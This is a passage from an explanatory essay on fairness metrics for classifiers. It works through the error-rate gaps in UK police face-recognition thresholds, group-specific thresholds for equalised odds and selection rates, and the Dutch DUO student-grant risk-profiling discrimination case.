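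The two gaps harm different people. Missing a suspect spares that person the burden of being found but harms the investigation and the victim of the crime. A false positive puts that burden on someone who has no connection with the picture. Anyone who cares most about wrongful suspicion would therefore prefer the gap at 0.9 to the gap at 0.8.

The choice is less stark at 0.85, where the highest FPR for any ethnic group is 0.6 per cent and the groups' TPRs differ by at most 2.4 percentage points. On the test pictures, this threshold looks better than the settings on either side of it, unless even a few false positives are unacceptable. But CCTV stills are usually of lower quality than the test pictures, and the laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold to suit their images.

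As with COMPAS, a stricter threshold can narrow the gap in FPRs in percentage points while widening the ratio. When the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the difference between the FPRs for Black and white subjects falls from 39 percentage points to 5.5, but the ratio grows from about 4 to more than 100. People in the database are at less risk of a false match at 0.8 in every group, but a larger share of the remaining errors falls on Asian and Black people.

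### How much a match is worth

An operator looking at a list of candidates needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which depends on the base rate, the share of searches that are for someone in the database. Nobody has published that base rate. The table shows the PPV for three assumed base rates, calculated from the test's error rates at a threshold of 0.8.

| Assumed base rate | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
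|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 34% | 27% | 17% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 73% | 67% | 53% |
| 50% | 99.96% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

If 10 per cent of searches concern someone in the database, a search that lists anyone is right 99.6 per cent of the time for white subjects and two-thirds of the time for Black subjects. For Black women, it is right only slightly more than half the time. An officer who had learned from searches for white suspects that a match is nearly always right would trust matches for Black suspects far too much.

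The contrast is sharper near the threshold. When a Black subject is not in the database, the best match scores between 0.80 and 0.85 in 4.9 per cent of searches. When the subject is in the database, the true match scores in that range in 2.4 per cent of searches. For white subjects, the figures are 0.04 per cent and 1.8 per cent. With the same 10 per cent base rate, a match in this range is correct about 5 per cent of the time for Black subjects and about 83 per cent of the time for white subjects. Calibration within groups therefore fails, and would hold only if the odds that a searched person is in the database were about 90 times as high for Black people as for white people.

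These predictive values come from the test, and they may be much lower in real searches. The national database has about 100 times as many photographs, and each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If comparisons were independent, the white FPR would rise from 0.04 per cent to about 4 per cent in a database of 19 million, and the Black FPR would rise from 5.5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. These figures aren't forecasts, because comparisons are not independent and the real database has a different mix of faces, but they suggest that the test's rates are not a reliable indication of how many false matches police see.

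The base rate may also be low. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches of the national database and a separate database of child abuse images, or 2 per cent. The share of people searched for who were in one of the databases could be higher, because the count includes only the matches that were found.

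### Who gets wrongly listed

As the laboratory points out, a false positive in a face search puts at risk the people with photographs in the database, who may become potential suspects because they resemble someone else. The unknown person in the searched picture loses nothing, whereas in most classifiers a false positive harms the person whose data goes in. People who are wrongly matched usually belong to the same demographic group as the searched face, so a high FPR in searches for Black women mostly puts other Black women at risk.

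Their exposure to false matches also depends on whose faces the police search for. The laboratory worked out who would appear as the top candidate in false matches at a threshold of 0.7. It first assumed equal numbers of searches for each group, then searches in proportion to arrests in England and Wales. The last column gives each group's share of those arrests, calculated from the counts in the report.

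| Group | False top candidates, equal searches | False top candidates, searches follow arrests | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Asian men | 19% | 27% | 7.2% |
| Black women | 37% | 9% | 1.0% |
| Black men | 12% | 16% | 8.6% |
| White women | 8% | 14% | 13.3% |
| White men | 4% | 29% | 69.2% |

When each group is searched equally often, Black women are the largest group among the false candidates and white men the smallest. When searches are in proportion to arrests, white men become the largest group. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searched faces can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does. That is true of the make-up of the lists, but the algorithm's bias is still visible in the second case, where Black women are 1 per cent of the arrests and 9 per cent of the false candidates, while white men are 69 per cent of the arrests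 and only 29 per cent of the false candidates.

The mix also changes the overall FPR, which falls from 34 per cent with equal searches to 13 per cent when searches follow arrests. The software is no better, but white men, who have the lowest FPR, now account for most of the searches. A force that published only its overall rate would therefore hide the gap between groups.

Police decisions about whom to search for can add to the disparity. Ethnic minority people make up about 7 per cent of the population in South Wales but were 24 per cent of the people officers chose for face checks on a phone in 2025, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Those checks use a different procedure, but a similar imbalance in searches of the national database would produce more false candidates from the groups with the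 highest FPRs.

### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs knew about the problem more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. In September 2024, the laboratory found that false matches were more likely in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

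The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. In its documents, the council acknowledges that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but describes a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces said that a once-effective tactic now gave results of little use.

Pete Fussey, a professor who formerly reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told the reporters that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also said that more matches don't always help the police, because officers waste time on the wrong ones.

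The fall from 56 to 14 per cent cannot settle this disagreement, because it counts true and false matches together. Suppose again that 10 per cent of searches concern someone in the database. Of every 100 searches, 42 lost their potential matches, and at most 10 of those matches could have been right, so the higher threshold would have removed at least 32 false leads. If half of all searches concern someone in the database, all 42 could have been right. On the laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 lowers the overall FPR from 32.6 to 0.2 per cent and the TPR only from 99.8 to 97.4 per cent. More true matches would be lost with blurred pictures, so the forces' complaint may have been justified. But the council needed to know how many of the lost leads were correct, which the figures in the documents do not show.

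The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that at the police setting, the software finds more than 99 per cent of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, the overall TPR is 99.0 per cent at a threshold of 0.8 and lower at stricter settings. This suggests that the police threshold is about 0.8 or below, where the gaps in FPRs are large.

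The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also been unaware of the bias. It said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Essex Police responded differently to a similar concern, pausing its live face-recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

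### Human checks and a replacement algorithm

The government's main defence is that people make the decisions, not the software. An operator and an investigating officer must both examine a match. The council's documents record no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match.

Human review can remove many false positives without removing the disparity between groups. If reviewers rejected nine out of ten false matches in every group and kept all the true ones, the PPV for Black subjects would rise from 67 to 95 per cent, still assuming a 10 per cent base rate, but the ratio between the groups' FPRs would stay the same. To reduce that ratio, reviewers would have to reject a larger share of false matches in the groups that get more of them.

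The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined these safeguards in a November 2026 report. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Searches can therefore wrongly return people who should no longer be in the database.

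CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, attributes two further figures to the inspectors: police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. The share under the stricter threshold was 14 per cent. If 10 per cent of the 291,341 searches were for someone in the database, at least 64 of every 74 that returned a match listed only the wrong people.

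A week before the report came out, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog. The government had also bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the laboratory found settings at which the new algorithm is highly accurate with no significant variation between demographic groups.

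This is encouraging, but the summary gives no error rates by group, and those rates can differ in ways that matter even when a test finds "no significant variation". The laboratory also found no significant variation in the old algorithm's false positive rates at a threshold of 0.85, where the rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white women.

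## Setting thresholds by group to equalise error rates

An institution that knows which group each person belongs to, and may legally use that information, can set a different threshold for each group. In the laboratory's face searches, for example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 only for Black faces would have brought their FPR much closer to the rate for white faces. Separate thresholds can equalise one error rate, but equalising both the TPR and the FPR usually also requires deciding some cases at random.

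### The procedure

Hardt and colleagues use an existing score without changing the model that produces it. To set the thresholds, they need a past sample with each person's score, group and true outcome. Each new decision then depends only on the person's score and group.

1. Plot each group's ROC curve from the sample.
2. Work out which points each group can reach. With lotteries between thresholds, a group can reach its curve's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the curve.
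3. Find the area that all the groups can reach. At each FPR, its upper edge follows the group with the lowest curve.
4. Pick the cheapest point on that edge, given the costs of a false positive and a false negative.
5. For each group, find the threshold, or the pair of thresholds, that lands on this point. With a pair, everyone above the higher threshold gets the positive decision and nobody below the lower one does. People in between get it with a fixed probability.

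Step 5 uses a lottery because a single threshold keeps a group on its own curve. Two curves may meet only at the corners of the graph, or at a point with a poor balance of errors. Three or more curves are very unlikely to all cross at the same point. At least one group therefore usually has to operate below its curve. Without a lottery, the only way to put a group there is to reject some people while accepting others with lower scores.

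Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because the groups need only have the same TPR. If scores are continuous, every group can reach any TPR, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives the same result for equal FPRs alone.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that correcting a nearly optimal score gives a rule that is nearly optimal among those with equalised odds. Let d be the largest difference, in any group and at any threshold, between the score's TPR or FPR and that of the best possible score. If no error has a loss greater than 1, the corrected rule's average loss is within 2√2·d of the lowest that any rule with equalised odds could achieve. For d = 0.01, the margin is about 0.028. The guarantee compares the rule only with others that have equalised odds, so it doesn't limit how much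 equalising can increase the loss.

### Equal error rates for G and H

The curves for G and H cross at (0.10, 0.40). The course can reach that point in G by admitting 250 of the 400 people in the top band, and in H by admitting the whole top band and 96 of the 200 people in the middle band. It then makes 610 errors, including turning away 492 people who would finish.

G has the lower curve to the left of the crossing and H has the lower curve to the right. The edge of the shared area therefore has corners at (0, 0), (0.10, 0.40), (0.176, 0.5625) and (1, 1). The two groups contain 1,180 non-finishers and 820 finishers, so a shared operating point produces this many errors:

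1,180 · FPR + 820 · (1 − TPR)

The four corners give 820, 610, 567 and 1,180 errors. The third, H's operating point at a threshold of 0.5, gives the fewest.

H can keep that threshold, but G has to move to a point below its curve. One way is to admit 322 of the 400 people in G who scored 0.8 and 48 of the 200 who scored 0.5, which lets in 281 finishers and 88 non-finishers. A threshold of 0.8 in G would let in more finishers (320) and fewer non-finishers (80), but H cannot match the resulting error rates. Errors in G rise from 260 to 307, which raises the total from 520 to 567.

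| What must be equal | G: (FPR, TPR) | H: (FPR, TPR) | PPV, G and H | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 0.5 for both) | (0.36, 0.84) | (0.176, 0.5625) | 0.70, 0.60 | 520 |
| FPR | (0.176, 0.656) | (0.176, 0.5625) | 0.79, 0.60 | 520 |
| TPR | (0.141, 0.5625) | (0.176, 0.5625) | 0.80, 0.60 | 549 |
| FPR and TPR | (0.176, 0.5625) | (0.176, 0.5625) | 0.76, 0.60 | 567 |

Equalising the FPR alone adds no errors in this example, because the course does it by rejecting most of G's middle band, where admission and rejection are equally likely to be wrong. Equalising the TPR alone means admitting about 352 of the 400 people in G's top band. The course still needs a lottery to choose them, but only to break ties between applicants with the same score.

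The PPVs differ in every row, and with these base rates equalised odds cannot bring them together.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for people recorded as Asian, black, Hispanic or white. They treat not defaulting as the positive outcome, and define default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their imagined lender breaks even on loans to people with an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting, which means a bad loan loses about 4.6 times as much as a good one earns.

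| Rule | Threshold | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | for each group, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | one score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | one per group, with equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | two per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | one per group, with equal selection rates | 69.8% |

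Among applicants who would not default, black applicants were much less likely than white or Asian applicants to qualify under the two most profitable rules. The equal opportunity rule removed that gap but reduced profit by 7.2 per cent.

Equalised odds cost the lender well over twice as much because it could no longer use the score's better accuracy for white applicants. Every group had to have the same error rates as the group for which the score was least accurate, and people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

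These percentages are more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for estimating a real lender's losses. The researchers measured default on any account rather than on new loans, partly because the higher rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see. At the usual cutoff for prime loans, about 18 per cent of people defaulted on some account, but only about 2 per cent of new loans went into default.

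### Keeping the score calibrated

Equalised odds changes how likely a person given a particular decision is to have the outcome, as the PPVs of 0.76 and 0.60 show. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines how far error rates can be equalised while a score stays calibrated. It measures errors on the score itself, defining the FPR as the average score of people without the outcome and the FNR as one minus the average score of people with it. When base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score can equalise the FPR, the FNR or one weighted sum of the two across groups, but only one of these at a time.

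Their method makes the score worse for the group with the lower error. It picks a random share α of that group and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The score remains calibrated, because a random sample of a group has the outcome at the group's base rate. The share is:

α = (error of the worse-served group − error of the better-served group) / (error if everyone in the better-served group had the base rate − error of the better-served group)

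Suppose that finishers still averaged 0.64 in G but averaged 0.57 in H. The FNRs would be 0.36 and 0.43. Giving everyone in G a score of 0.50 would raise G's FNR by 0.14, to 0.50. The course would need to raise it by only 0.07 to match H's, so it would replace half of G's scores with 0.50.

The method fails with the real scores. Finishers in H average only 0.44, and G's finishers would average more than 0.44 even if the course gave everyone in G a score of 0.50. Equalising the FPR also fails, because even if everyone in H had a score of 0.32, H's non-finishers would average less than G's non-finishers, who average 0.36.

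Pleiss and colleagues also could not build a calibrated score for COMPAS that equalised the FPR for black and white defendants. On income data they equalised the FNR for men and women, but the FPR gap grew. Only a heart-disease dataset allowed a solution that added little error. There they equalised a weighted sum that counted a missed case three times as much as a false alarm, and the two age groups were nearly equal to begin with.

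They prove that no other calibrated method does better unless the underlying predictions improve. This limit does not apply to decisions made at a single cutoff, as the two-valued score for G and H showed.

### Later methods

A correction made for one threshold may fail if the institution later chooses another. *FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2024) avoids this by bringing the groups' entire ROC curves closer together, so that at every threshold the gaps between groups in FPR and TPR add up to no more than a tolerance ε.

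The method leaves the lower curve where it is. The points within ε of any point on that curve form a diamond, and the method moves the matching point of the higher curve to the diamond's edge. If the higher curve cuts the diamond, the new point is one of the crossing points. Otherwise, it is either the top corner, with a higher TPR than the lower group, or the left corner, with a lower FPR, whichever loses less area under the curve. A lottery then produces the new points. This method provably loses the least possible area if the points on the two curves are suitably spaced and the higher curve cuts each diamond at most twice.

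On income data, the curves for men and women were up to 0.08 apart, and bringing them within 0.05 of each other reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 per cent. The largest loss of accuracy in any experiment was about 2 per cent. The method assumes that one curve lies above the other, so it does not cover G and H. Vummintala and colleagues reply that the curves in their data crossed only where the FPR was below 0.2 or the TPR above 0.5, and that practitioners rarely work there. That last claim is hard to accept, because police face searches operate in that region.

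Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, let the institution set a tolerance for several gaps at once, including the gap in PPV. They search the groups' convex hulls for the most accurate set of operating points within those tolerances, then randomise to reach them while changing as few decisions as possible. With a tolerance of five percentage points for the selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV, the results were:

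| | COMPAS | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 0.68, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.69 |
| TPR gap before and after | 0.27, 0.03 | 0.24, 0.05 |
| FPR gap before and after | 0.19, 0.05 | 0.09, 0.03 |
| PPV gap before and after | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.23, 0.07 |
| FOR gap before and after | 0.03, 0.15 | 0.08, 0.23 |

The method set no tolerance for the FOR gap, which grew several times over on COMPAS. An ideal version of the method, given the test outcomes, was hardly more accurate, so the loss of accuracy comes from the requirements. Most of the loss seems to come from requiring similar PPVs. In the same COMPAS tests, a rival method with an accuracy of 0.67 left a PPV gap of 15 points but brought the other three gaps to six points or less.

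Jiang and Dobriban report changing only 6 per cent of decisions on COMPAS and 3 per cent on the income data. They count these changes after the method has already moved the group thresholds, so the figures leave out any decisions changed by that move. Changing 3 per cent of decisions could not by itself lower accuracy by ten points.

The simple procedure from 2016 still works well when the only goal is to equalise error rates. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compares more than 11,000 models on 11 prediction tasks. In every task, taking the most accurate model and adjusting its thresholds by group after training could match the best available combinations of accuracy and equal error rates, including those of models trained with fairness requirements.

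### When the correction helps and when it harms

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's version of the procedure to 21 combinations of model and dataset across eight evaluations, in areas such as criminal justice, law school, consumer loans, farm loans and healthcare. By the paper's figures, equalised odds narrowed the gap in error rates in 12 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2, but widened it in 4 of the 7 where it had been below 0.1. In one farm loan model, the gap grew from 0.07 to 0.18.

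Corrections aimed at equal selection rates followed a similar pattern. Narla traced the failures among models with large initial gaps to two avoidable mistakes. One is measuring gaps on very small groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and excluding them reduced one model's initial gap in error rates from 1.00 to 0.30.

The other mistake is to choose the thresholds on the data used to train the model. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its scores are far more accurate on that data than on new people. In a study of school pupils, thresholds chosen this way widened a random forest's selection-rate gap from 0.24 to 0.36, while thresholds chosen on separate data cut it to 0.01.

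The pattern is only suggestive, because five of the 14 cases with large gaps used the same law-school data and the small gaps came from three datasets. It still makes sense to measure the gap on separate data before correcting it, and to leave it uncorrected if it is small.

### Decisions by lottery

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, show how the lottery affects individual borrowers in the credit-score data. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a white applicant with a score of 25 has the same 50 per cent chance of a loan as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, though the risk of default is only 3 per cent higher than at 25. Black applicants in their group's lottery band have a 97.2 per cent chance. Hispanic applicants face no lottery, because their curve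 is the lowest at the chosen point.

Small and colleagues replace the fixed chance of a loan with one that rises smoothly with the score. The applicant with a score of 49.5 is then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25, depending on the formula. Accuracy and the gaps in error rates hardly change.

This deals with the sudden jumps and gives people a reason to improve their scores, but chance still decides some cases. Pleiss and colleagues, whose method also relies on chance, expect most practitioners to object, especially in healthcare and criminal justice. An institution that objects can settle for equal opportunity, which needs a lottery only to break ties.

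With equalised odds, the course rejects 78 people from G who scored 0.8 and admits everyone from H who scored 0.5. A smoother lottery would not help much with this difference between the groups either, because any lottery that gives G the same true and false positive rates must reject at least 54 people in G's top band.

### Levelling down

H's operating point is the same in every row of the table for the course. Under equalised odds, 139 people in G who would have finished lose their places, and nobody in H gains one. The course also avoids 92 wasted places, but it could have avoided more by using a threshold of 0.8 for G.

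Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can lower the threshold for Black patients until the extra false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the only way left to close it is to relabel some high-risk white patients as low-risk. This leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer without helping any Black patients.

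Levelling down happens because software looks for the most accurate way to make two rates equal, and changing the uncertain decisions in both groups adds the fewest errors. The course could equalise the TPR by raising H's to 0.84, but that would add 266 errors, compared with 29 for lowering G's. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the corrections raised the rate for one group and lowered it for the other. The gap alone doesn't show which rates rose or fell. In Narla's data on consumer loans, equalising selection rates meant predicting default for about 40 per cent of both the poorest and the richest borrowers. The model had previously predicted default for under 4 per cent of borrowers overall, while 20 per cent actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in how the software weighted errors.

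The objection is weaker when places are scarce, because a place that one group loses can go to the other. If the course had only 500 places, a single threshold would admit 320 finishers from G and 80 from H. Thresholds that equalise TPRs would admit 221 from G and 142 from H, which is 37 fewer finishers in total but 62 more from H. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified to remove an entrenched advantage in competition for scarce goods, or as a temporary way to press a company into improving its model. They think neither reason applies to cases like cancer detection, where finding one patient's tumour takes nothing from another.

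Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group and leave the better-served group's rate unchanged. If the course required a TPR of at least 0.70, G would keep its TPR of 0.84 and the course would admit 220 more people from H's bottom band. Of these, 44 would finish and 176 would drop out. Whether that helps H depends on how much an unfinished course harms the people who take it.

Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds for the incentives it creates. A lender that must give every group the error rates of the worst-predicted group has a reason to improve its predictions for that group and, unlike applicants, can pay for better data. The argument is sound for the lender, but the good borrowers it turns away in the meantime are also harmed. Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better features and more data first, and correcting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.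 Pleiss and colleagues likewise recommend improving COMPAS's predictions for black defendants.

Better information about H would help both groups in the course. Suppose interviews showed that 100 of H's 700 lowest scorers had an 80 per cent chance of finishing and the other 600 had a 10 per cent chance. H's curve would then lie above G's, and the best shared operating point would be (0.16, 0.64). The TPR would rise from 0.5625 to 0.64 in both groups, and total errors under equalised odds would fall from 567 to 484.

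## Setting thresholds by group to equalise selection rates or predictive values

Separate thresholds can also equalise either selection rates or predictive values, both of which authors call posterior probabilities. To equalise selection rates, an institution selects the same share of every group. To equalise predictive values, it sets the thresholds so that the people it selects are equally likely to have the outcome in every group. In the course, equal selection rates require a stricter threshold for G than for H, while equal predictive values require the reverse.

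### The same share of each group

For any number of places in a group, admitting the highest scorers admits the most people who would finish. To equalise selection rates, the course therefore makes the fewest errors by ranking each group separately and admitting the same top share of each. Suppose it admits 300 from each. In H these are the people in the top two bands, as before. In G the course picks them by lottery from the 400 people who scored 0.8, so G's FPR falls from 0.36 to 0.12 and its TPR from 0.84 to 0.48. The course then makes 580 errors about its 2,000 applicants, compared with 520 under one threshold and 567 under equalised odds.

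No other shared selection rate gives fewer errors. The total stays at 580 errors anywhere between 300 and 400 places per group, because each extra pair of places goes to someone in G's top band, who will probably finish, and someone in H's bottom band, who probably won't. A single threshold for the same 600 places would admit 450 people who finish, 30 more than this rule does.

On the ROC plane, G's line for a selection rate of 0.30 meets G's curve at (0.12, 0.48). H's line for the same rate is steeper and meets H's curve at (0.176, 0.5625).

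Bargh and colleagues show that the operating points would differ even if the two groups had the same ROC curve. The group with the lower base rate has a steeper line of constant selection rate, which meets the curve further to the right, at a higher TPR and a higher FPR. A smaller share of that group has the outcome, so selecting the same share of people from each group means going further down its ranking. Equal selection rates therefore favour its members over people with the same true outcome in the other group if selection is a benefit, and disadvantage them if it is a burden.

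### Testing selection rates when outcomes are unknown

Authorities mostly use equal selection rates to test systems they already have, because this does not require knowing the true outcomes. Random checks would supply the outcomes that fraud audits usually lack. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes several obstacles to such checks, based on interviews with 14 data professionals. For example, inspectors see little point in visiting people who are almost certainly innocent, and the sample must be very large when violations are rare.

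An auditor may not need a list of the people who were rejected, because they can compare a group's share of those selected with its share of a reference population. In an example from Weerts, a journalist knows who has started a computer science degree but not who applied. Men make up 60 per cent of the students and 50 per cent of the school pupils with suitable subjects. The gap might come from who applied rather than from whom the university chose, so the result depends heavily on the reference population.

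An auditor can also compare selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Weerts describes an employer whose software selects 60 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women. Among applicants with little experience, it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. Among those with a lot, it selects 80 per cent of both. Differences in experience account for most of the gap, but someone still has to decide whether experience is a fair requirement for the job.

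A rule can pass the test and still treat one group much worse. If the course ranked G's applicants carefully but drew its 300 from H by lottery, both selection rates would still be 0.30. Only 96 of H's 320 future finishers would get in, instead of 180.

Requiring equal selection rates can also reject a selection method that has equal false positive rates. In another of Weerts's examples, an agency selects 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women for a check, even though it selects 10 per cent of innocent people of each sex. Among people who have broken a rule, it selects 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women. By the formula for a missing base rate, 60 per cent of all the men and 25 per cent of all the women must have broken a rule.

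### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students can get a non-resident grant only if they live away from the family home (Times Higher Education, *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted*, 2024). From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple set of rules with three inputs: type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents. The profile scored more than 350,000 students. Officials then picked students by hand for a closer check, which could include a home visit.

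None of the three inputs includes ethnicity, but in June 2023 the broadcaster NOS and the news website Investico reported that DUO accused students with ethnic minority roots of fraud noticeably more often than others. They had spoken to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students, according to DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024). The education ministry asked the consultancy PwC to investigate, and in March 2024 PwC concluded that DUO had indirectly discriminated. The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

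These early findings rested on surnames and estimates, because DUO does not record where students or their parents come from. In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied the missing counts, covering more than 300,000 students between 2014 and 2022. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit group that DUO had commissioned, compared each group's share of the students at every stage of the process with its share of all grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* lists the results:

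- The risk profile gave higher scores to students with a non-European migration background, because more of them were in vocational education or lived near their parents.
- Selection by hand made the imbalance worse.
- DUO found more misuse in this group, mainly because it checked the group more.
- Many of the students who appealed belonged to this group, but the appeal procedure itself showed no bias.

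According to Weerts, officials selected students with a non-European background for a home visit six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) adds that students of non-European descent received more visits even when the profile rated their risk as low. The profile's inputs cannot easily explain a gap between students in the same risk category.

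Could a real difference in misuse explain a sixfold gap? Dividing the formula for the selection rate by the base rate gives:

q/p = TPR + (1 − p)/p · FPR

The right side falls as p rises. If officials had the same TPR and FPR in both groups, and did better than chance, the ratio of the selection rates could not exceed the ratio of the base rates, so misuse would have to be at least six times as common among students with a non-European background. The extra checks had inflated DUO's record of detected misuse, so that record could not establish this.

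In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence is invalid if it comes from a checking process that indirectly discriminates. The following month the minister announced 61 million euros in compensation for more than 10,000 students. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) called for strict regulation of all such profiling.

Holstege and colleagues later investigated whether an auditor could have spotted the problem without data on origin. Their software repeatedly splits the students into clusters that differ in how often the profile rated them high-risk, then tests on separate data whether the most extreme cluster really differs from the rest. That cluster contained more vocational students and more students living near their parents, which matched the group worst affected in the official counts. DUO could have run this kind of search years earlier, but it would still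 have needed outside figures to learn that the pattern was related to ethnicity.

### What the Dutch framework asks

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) set out its rules for risk profiling in *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025). The framework covers nationality and race, which in Dutch law includes ethnic origin. An enforcement body may never use race as a criterion in a risk profile, even if race is statistically linked to violations.

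Neutral criteria can also make an indirect distinction. This happens when a profile gives people in an ethnic or national group a higher chance of a check than they would have under random sampling. The institute lists criteria that are well known to do so, including postcode, income, language skills and vocational education, one of DUO's three inputs. An organisation that uses one of them must justify the difference:

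1. The profile must serve a legitimate aim, such as enforcing a law that the organisation has the power to enforce.
2. It must find more violations than random checks would. The organisation has to show this in a trial without real sanctions, and should measure the contribution of each criterion separately.
3. There must be no reasonable alternative. A method that makes less distinction between groups counts as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well.
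4. The gain must outweigh the harm. A home visit weighs more than an unnoticed check of a register, and a minor violation justifies less than a threat to life.

The organisation must also look for known links with race or nationality before it starts, follow up signs of discrimination, and run periodic statistical checks for unequal effects.

Under this framework, unequal selection rates therefore start an inquiry, and an organisation can in principle defend them. But it probably cannot remove them by setting a separate threshold for each ethnic group, because that would make ethnicity a criterion in the profile. An agency that found a gap would instead have to drop or change the criteria behind it, or check more people at random.

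Bargh and colleagues object that the framework recommends testing selection rates but does not explicitly mention the FPR or the FNR, although both kinds of error can do serious harm. They also warn that testing a model during development is not enough, because its selection rates in use depend on the base rates of the people an agency applies it to. They consider equal selection rates irrelevant where only equal error rates matter, which they suggest is the case in court judgments.

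One argument for the test is that selection is itself a harm. Weerts notes that in Dutch law a check based on a risk profile counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows. A second argument is that the recorded outcomes may be wrong. If an agency records honest mistakes as fraud, people whose first language is not Dutch may appear to commit more fraud. Error rates calculated from those records would make the extra checks on these people look accurate, but their higher selection rate would still be visible.

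Both arguments seem right, but they support different conclusions. A large gap in selection rates is a good reason to demand an explanation, as the DUO case shows, but equal selection rates are only weak evidence that a system is fair. The second step of the framework could supply much of what Bargh and colleagues want, because the random checks used to test a profile would also give an estimate of each group's base rate. To calculate these rates, the agency would need group data, perhaps through the statistics office, and enough random checks in every group.

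### Why one threshold leaves the predictive values unequal

If the scores have the same distribution in every group, any common threshold gives equal selection rates. If the distributions match among people with the outcome and among people without it, any common threshold gives equalised odds. Benger and Ligett stress that calibration is not preserved in this way when a threshold is applied. Calibration determines how likely the outcome is at each score, but not how many people in each group have that score, which is why the course's PPVs are 0.70 and 0.60 at a threshold of 0.5.

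The course can equalise the PPVs at 0.70 by admitting fewer people from H. It takes all 100 from H's top band and only 50 of the 200 in the middle band. Of these 150 people, 105 would finish. The FOR is now 0.25 in H and 0.20 in G, and H's TPR drops from 0.5625 to 0.33. The course has met a target of equal PPVs by halving the number of places for the group that already had fewer. That is a strong reason to look at the people it rejects as well. Sufficiency, the stricter measure, requires equal FORs as well as equal PPVs.

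### Earlier routes to equal PPV and FOR

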